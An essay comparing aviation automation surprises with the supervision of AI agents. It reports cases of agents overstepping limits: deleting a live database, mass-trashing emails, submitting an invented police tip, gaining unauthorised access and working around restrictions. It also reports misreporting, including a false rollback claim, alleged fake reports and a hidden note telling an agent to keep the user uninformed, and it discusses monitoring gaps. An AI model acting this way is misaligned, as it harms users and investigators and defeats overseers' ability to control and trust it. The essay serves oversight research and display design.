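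Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. These instructions remained in effect, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had evidently not foreseen that made-up text on an ordinary form could mislead a murder investigation. Anthropic thought the model was probably producing example content, as the task required, and not trying to deceive anyone.

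Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police in early October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about it until then. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Because the tip was labelled as spam, no detective followed it up, and Anthropic lost one way it might have heard about the incident sooner. Its own monitoring also seems to have missed it. After finding this and other cases, the company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

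Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what an agent did. That scan missed a group of transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. People cannot read that many records, and a filter can miss problems its designers did not think to look for.

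The cybersecurity tests also involved a wrong belief about the available tools. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The people who set up the tests apparently also thought Claude had no internet access. In such a case, the human and machine pictures can agree and both be wrong, just as pilots and an autopilot can rely on the same false altitude.

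### Which of these were automation surprises

All three incidents were automation surprises under the broad definition, because in each one a system did something that the people responsible for it had not expected. But that definition would also cover almost any malfunction or disobeyed order. A more useful test is whether someone supervising the agent misunderstood its settings or rules in a way that a better display could have corrected.

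| | OpenClaw | Replit | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent will wait for approval | The freeze will prevent changes | The list of prohibitions is sufficient (inferred) |
| Behaviour | Trashes emails in bulk | Deletes a live database | Submits an invented tip |
| Display | Commands visible, loss of the instruction not | Chat included a false statement about recovery | A record of the run, apparently unread |
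| Discovery | During the deletion, from the chat | After the deletion | 72 days later |

The OpenClaw case is the closest to a cockpit surprise. If Yue's explanation is right, the instruction stopped governing the agent's behaviour without a command from her, and nothing in the chat showed the change. Leaving the agent to work was right only while the instruction applied, so this was a mode error of omission, like the one near Renmark.

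The Replit deletion was partly an automation surprise. A label showing that the agent could still write to the live database would have corrected Lemkin's understanding of the freeze. But the agent also disobeyed a clear instruction, which he could not have predicted from its settings.

The police tip happened mainly because the instructions had a gap, and people were then slow to detect it. Nobody seems to have been following the run, so this was not a case of a supervisor losing track of it.

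Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies most of its other cases as "persistence", in which the model cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases did not result from a person misunderstanding the restriction, though a better display might expose the workaround sooner. The autopilots in the accidents followed rules that the crews had misunderstood, or used false data, but they did not look for a way around a rule that kept them from reaching a target.

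### When the supervised system writes the report

In most of the aircraft accidents, the annunciator was correct and the crew missed or misunderstood it, but an agent's account of its own work can be false. If Lemkin had accepted the Replit agent's answer about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could fully restore. Fortune wrote that the agent may have made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options, though the result for the user is the same. Lemkin concluded that he should have challenged the answer.

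NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. If he was right, a supervisor who read only the reports would have thought the work was going better than it was. One user's experience cannot show how often agents misreport their work, but this agent gave its false answer about the rollback when Lemkin most needed accurate information.

Aircraft instruments also give false readings, but the crew of Flight 1951 had a second altimeter to compare with the faulty one. An agent's report may be the only account the user reads, and unlike an altimeter reading, it often includes reasons that make it more convincing.

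Those reasons are weak evidence of what went wrong. The Replit agent's explanation for the deletion was that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The model generated that explanation afterward, when asked, and it is not a record of the process that led to the deletion. A log of the commands and their results would be much better evidence, provided the agent could not edit it.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

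Programmers were among the first people to supervise agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. They described four kinds of supervision:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task
- working out a plan with the agent
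- watching the agent while it worked
- reviewing the result afterwards

The first two happen before the agent has changed anything. Earlier research focused on people who respond to an agent's mistakes or review its output, so it left out much of the work of supervising an agent.

The developers found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect supervision. Pilots do something similar when they follow the aircraft's speed and height instead of reading the annunciator. A test, like an airspeed reading, shows the result without relying on the system's description of what it is doing. But code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a test is a weaker check if the agent wrote it.

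Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, who found many of them through personal contacts. Interviews also can't show how many errors the developers missed. The study is a good guide to what skilled users try to do, but it does not measure how well their methods work. The researchers expected less experienced users to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

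### More understanding, more errors

Pilots often make mistakes because they don't understand the automation, so explaining AI systems more fully to their users might help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each had limited time to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions.

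Before starting, half the design's participants, chosen at random, watched a video on how to use the assistant. The others watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers expected the fuller explanation to make people more careful.

The people who saw it understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their finished letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made them trust it too much.

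The result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that mental models are unimportant. A person can spot a spelling mistake without knowing how the assistant works, so the extra knowledge had little chance to help. By contrast, a 737 pilot who understands the autothrottle knows which lever should move and when. The assistant also wasn't an agent, since participants saw each suggestion and chose whether to use it.

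The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a preliminary study with eight people, the difference went the other way. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by those who saw the basic video and 11% of those accepted by people who saw the fuller one. Such a reversal is not surprising with so few people, and the main study's 48 participants are still a small sample.

### What 695 incidents have in common

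Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in public reports of AI incidents. They selected 950 of the 3,754 records in two incident databases that seemed to involve agents, and checked these against the original news reports. They kept 695 in which something had gone wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

They define "agent" broadly, including chatbots that a person directs at every turn. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent doing more than its user thought they had delegated, or a user being unable to intervene in time. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent worked by itself between check-ins (high autonomy).

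All 12 kinds appeared at both low and high autonomy, but how much people could find out, stop or undo differed between the two. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made unwanted declarations of love to a journalist, who could have closed the window. In a high-autonomy case, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug but took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It was working with an engineer's elevated access and without the required second sign-off. Many of the people affected had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

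Wang and colleagues draw on the aviation research but think it has limits when applied to AI agents. Pilots are trained to operate automation with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users give agents open-ended requests. A pilot can also look at a display again, but a user may be unable to undo what an agent has done to a file or an account. The second difference is smaller than it sounds, because the crews at Strasbourg and Cali could not reverse their descents in time either.

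The collection is incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had initially passed over and found that 23 (8.2%) should have been included. If the same share applied to all 2,775 such records, they would have missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure types seems more reliable than any count based on the collection. Like aviation incident reports, the databases also leave out uneventful use, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

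The reports seldom gave consistent details of what approval an agent needed, what it could reach or whether it ran in the background, so Wang and colleagues had to reduce these settings to the two levels of autonomy. Investigators of the crashes at Bangalore and Strasbourg had a similar problem because the flight recorders had not stored what the pilots selected. They could partly compensate for the missing selections with simulations and flight data, which news stories about AI agents rarely provide.

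## Which cockpit lessons apply to AI agents

Unlike news stories, software developers' fault reports often record which settings an agent was using. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public fault reports to reconstruct 30 episodes in which a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI) did not behave as its user expected.

In 17 of the episodes, a control worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Only three involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In five others, the user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it, and in the last five, the user did not know the agent could do what it did. Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so these counts can't show how common each problem is. But the 17 cases resemble cockpit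 surprises closely enough that aviation's rules for displays are worth testing on agents.

### What is active and what has changed

The FAA's *14CFR 25.1329* (1978) required aircraft to show the current autopilot mode if the autopilot could be coupled to navigation equipment. The position of a selector switch did not count. A switch shows what the pilot selected, which may differ from what the system is doing. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, keeps that restriction and also requires that crews be able to see armed modes and mode changes.

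Like a switch, an agent's list of settings can be misleading. One Gemini CLI user wrote rules against deleting branches (separate lines of work in a code project) and running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project found that the program loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. Some Codex users had the opposite problem. They had chosen full access without approval requests, but a hidden policy blocked deletions they had authorised.

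A display should therefore show which limits the software enforces, such as those on file or network access. For a written instruction, it can show that the model has the text, but not that the model will follow it. An agent's goal is also harder to display than a target altitude. A Gemini CLI user asked the agent, roughly, to delete only old, unused files and to show them first, but it deleted thousands of current notes. A commenter pointed out that the request, which had no punctuation, could be misread.

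Pilots miss many mode changes even when the annunciator marks them with a box. The FAA's guidance on the autopilot rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), says that a label alone may not be enough when workload is high. It recommends that manufacturers consider an alert where missing the change would be dangerous.

For an agent, the changes worth announcing include compaction, new permissions and updates that alter a default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode, in which software handles many approvals, the default on every subscription plan. It had been the default on only some plans, so other users could update and find the program starting in a different mode. In one of Yan's cases, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions and automatic checks for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

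A box that marks a mode change on the cockpit annunciator for ten seconds would be useless to someone who has left an agent running for three hours. The agent's notice has to stay until the user returns, so its display needs a history, which the annunciator lacks. The program running the agent can record that compaction has shortened the model's context, but it can't reliably predict how the shorter text will change the model's behaviour.

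### What comes next and what it depends on

An agent's closest equivalent to an armed mode is its plan, but the model can depart from a plan after any step. One Claude Code user reported that the agent failed to move some folders because the destination was not empty, then deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories that had no backup.

The next command is a more reliable preview because the program has the exact text before running it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) suggests that agents ask permission for actions that are costly, irreversible or possibly against the user's wishes, and perhaps take other actions without asking, to avoid overloading the user. This is sensible, but the program has to recognise which actions are irreversible, even though the same command can delete either a temporary file or the only copy of a thesis.

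The crew of Flight 1951 needed to know which altimeter the autothrottle was using. Similarly, an agent's user needs to know which files, instructions and search results the model has. Wang and colleagues argue that information becomes harder to trace to its source as agents retrieve, transform and pass it on before it reaches the user.

A program can list the text in an AI model's working memory and the source of each piece, but it can't show how much each piece affected the result. The 737's autothrottle compared the radio height with 27 feet, so an engineer can work out exactly what a false reading will do. There is no such rule for predicting how a paragraph in a model's working memory will affect its output.

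### Labels and lost protections

The 737 used the label RETARD for two modes with different protections. Some agent systems use clearer names. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing with a level called "assist", at which the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but asks before the riskier ones. The name "approve" could still mislead a user, because at that level the agent edits files in the user's project folders without asking.

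Claude Code's plan mode is similarly ambiguous. It normally blocks edits to source files until the user approves the plan, but it doesn't block them in a terminal session where the option to bypass permissions is available.

Removing a mode can be better than renaming it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes failed to leave its plan mode and could not change files until someone intervened. The developers removed the mode and gave planning to a separate agent with read-only tools.

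The crews of Asiana 214 and Air France 447 had only subtle indications that a protection was gone. In its guidance, the FAA now asks for a sound or visual alert if the autopilot stays on but drops out of approach mode. An agent could likewise warn its user, or stop, when it loses a safeguard that restricts it to certain files.

This works only if the software can detect that a protection has been lost. One Codex user had set a filter to keep the agent from seeing certain stored values, which can include passwords. The filter removed them, but another feature then restored them from a saved copy. A display of the filter's setting would have looked normal. Yan therefore recommends a visible record that a check ran when the agent acted, and a safe default when the program can't determine whether a protection is working.

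### A display that would have exposed a mismatch

One Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. Claude Code loaded these rules only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, which did not load the rules. A shell command put an invisible character in a text file, and the damaged file reached the project's shared history and backups before the user noticed days later.

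Here is how a status display might have looked just before that edit. The details are invented, but a program could obtain this kind of information without querying the model.

| Line | Display | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Edit notes/plan.md with a shell command | The command waiting to run |
| Approval | Auto: you will not be asked | Permission setting |
| Rules for this folder | **1 file found, 0 loaded** | Project files compared with working memory |
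| Commands checked against deny rules | 12 of the last 12 | Log of checks |
| Since you last looked | Older messages summarised at 14:10 | Event log |
| Undo | Saved version from 13:55 | Project history |

The third line shows that the model did not have the rules, though the user believed they applied. The program should also pause before the edit, because the user might not be watching.

The fourth line is for faults like the one in Gemini CLI. Showing fourteen active rules beside "0 of the last 12" would have made the contradiction obvious. The same approach might have helped Summer Yue, whose agent apparently lost her instruction to wait. The program could have checked whether the instruction was still in working memory, but a search for her exact words would cause a false alarm if the summary had rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning.

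This display has limits too. A program can't always tell which files a shell command will change, so it may detect the missing rules only after the command has run. "Loaded" would mean that the model had the rules, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model would obey them. Even if loaded, the rules might not have prevented this particular error.

### How agents differ from autopilots

The eCFR requires aircraft equipment to behave predictably. An AI agent's permission modes could meet that requirement, because there are a limited number of them and developers can document each one. Claude Code's command for selecting a mode, for example, lists six. This reasoning doesn't extend to the model's behaviour within a mode, because nobody can write down all the rules the model follows.

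*Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in the workplace, found that people were still caught off guard after repeated use and could not turn their experience into what they would call expertise. Experienced pilots are also still surprised by their systems, but they can usually find an explanation in the system's rules, while an agent's user may have no equivalent rules to learn.

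Pilots also have training and licences. In the Federal Register (2013), the FAA said that aviation safety depends on equipment design, training, pilot qualifications and operating procedures. Many people who use AI agents have only the equipment, so its display has to include more explanation. Experience with computers doesn't remove the problem, since most of the people in Yan's cases were experienced developers.

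An annunciator's labels come from the state of the software, but an agent's account of its work is generated text and may not match what it did. A display built from logs avoids some of these errors, though software messages can also mislead. In one case, Claude Code added a note to a tool's output falsely stating that the user or a code-checking program had changed some files, with an instruction not to tell the user. Nothing distinguished the note from an attack, so a second agent reasonably mistook it for a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions.

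An airline crew flies one aircraft, but one person can run many agents. If 20 agents each need a decision every ten minutes, that person faces one every 30 seconds on average. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts an outage in which agents try to repair a system and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs while the agents kept trying to fix it. This is a forecast, but the pilots at Nagoya struggled with the automatic trim in a similar way.

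Agents are usually easier to stop than aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that a process can shut down automatically if this is simple and cheap, whereas an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised. But stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. A user can restore a file from a good copy, but can't take back an email that someone has read. In Yan's 30 episodes, users fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight, and tried and failed in another eight. One user typed "STOP" and the agent stopped editing, but it then ran a command to restore earlier versions of files without checking for unsaved work.

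### Bainbridge's ironies and the people who supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, called it an irony when a solution has the opposite of its expected effect. Designers automate work because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators have to take over in rare emergencies, but their skills fade while the machine does the routine work. They also have to check a computer that their employer installed because it makes better decisions than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

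Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, drew four lessons from Bainbridge and aviation for AI assistants:

- People are poor at watching for rare events, even when highly motivated.
- Someone who has not been following the work will struggle to take over suddenly.
- People lose practical and mental skills that they stop using.
- People may accept a machine's output too readily, or fail to act unless it alerts them.

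Sellen and Horvitz recommend keeping people involved in the work and in charge of it. They also suggest sometimes reversing the roles so that software monitors people, as a spell-checker does. The advice is reasonable, but it extends research on older automation and isn't based on tests of AI assistants. They acknowledge that human oversight doesn't improve every decision, and that little is known about how handing work to AI affects people's skills.

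The "co-pilot" metaphor appeals to people because a co-pilot works under the pilot's direction. *Enough AI copilots we need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025) retells an objection by the computer scientist Mark Weiser. A virtual co-pilot might shout a warning about another aircraft, but Weiser preferred a cockpit that kept the pilot naturally aware of nearby traffic. The argument for better mode displays is similar, although a person who has stopped looking at the display still needs an alert.

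*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more material than its user can properly review and keeps asking for approval, so the user begins to approve without much thought. The user also gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at judging it.

Mitchell and colleagues make clear that this is largely Bainbridge's argument, but they add a feedback loop. If developers train models on approvals as a sign of success, the models may learn to produce plans that tired people approve easily. Ordinary autopilots do not learn from their pilots in this way.

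Proposed remedies for approval fatigue and lost skill include asking people to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice, and having people regularly work without AI. The evidence for approval fatigue is more direct than the evidence for lost skill. Much of the evidence on skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and it doesn't establish that years of supervising agents would make people worse at supervising them. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

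In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) ask how much skill an organisation needs to keep in case its automatic checker fails. In their mathematical model, a better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation invests less in practice.

| Automatic checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
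|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from real workplaces. The closest evidence Gan and Gan cite is a study of colonoscopies done without AI. The rate at which doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI for other procedures. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove the doctors lost skill.

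Retraining after a failure may come too late. If people keep a share *q* of their skill each period, and new training first helps after *L* periods, they need to start with

*starting skill* = *required skill* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

If skill falls by 10% per period and training takes four periods, they need 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill. Gan and Gan cite nuclear power, where US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active.

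### Overload, automatic checks and aviation's safety record

One objection to better displays is that people already have too much to read. Twenty agents with six status lines each would give one user 120 lines. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights confuse operators. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea of irony to the human factors field's own remedies, including better design.

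A display could reduce the load by showing only mismatches and lost protections, with the rest available on request. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions so the user can review them together. But hiding routine information is risky because, as Bainbridge noted, a display that suits normal work can conceal the beginning of a fault. Yan offers the design requirements as ideas to test, so the right amount of detail for an agent's user is still unknown.

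Another objection is that software should do the checking. Bainbridge largely agreed, since people can't watch effectively for rare faults and need automatic alarms. But a checker also has to know what the user wanted. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents. When the checkers worked from the users' original requests, they approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

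In the paper, the checkers did better when they had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. So automatic checking still needs a shared representation of the task. Software can check many more actions than a person can, but the user has to set the limits, and someone has to notice if the checker stops working.

The strongest objection is that airline flying became much safer during the decades in which it automated, and automation deserves some of the credit. The FAA says in its guidance that newer flight guidance systems can improve safety and reduce workload. A few accidents don't justify having pilots fly everything by hand, or having people do every task an agent can do better.

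Besides adding automation, airlines trained crews in simulators, learned from accident investigations and worked under rules for displays and pilot qualifications. The overall safety record can't show how much each of these contributed, so it gives little assurance about AI agents that lack most of them. It also doesn't justify leaving a confusing display alone. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus kept the A320's automation but changed the confusing display window.
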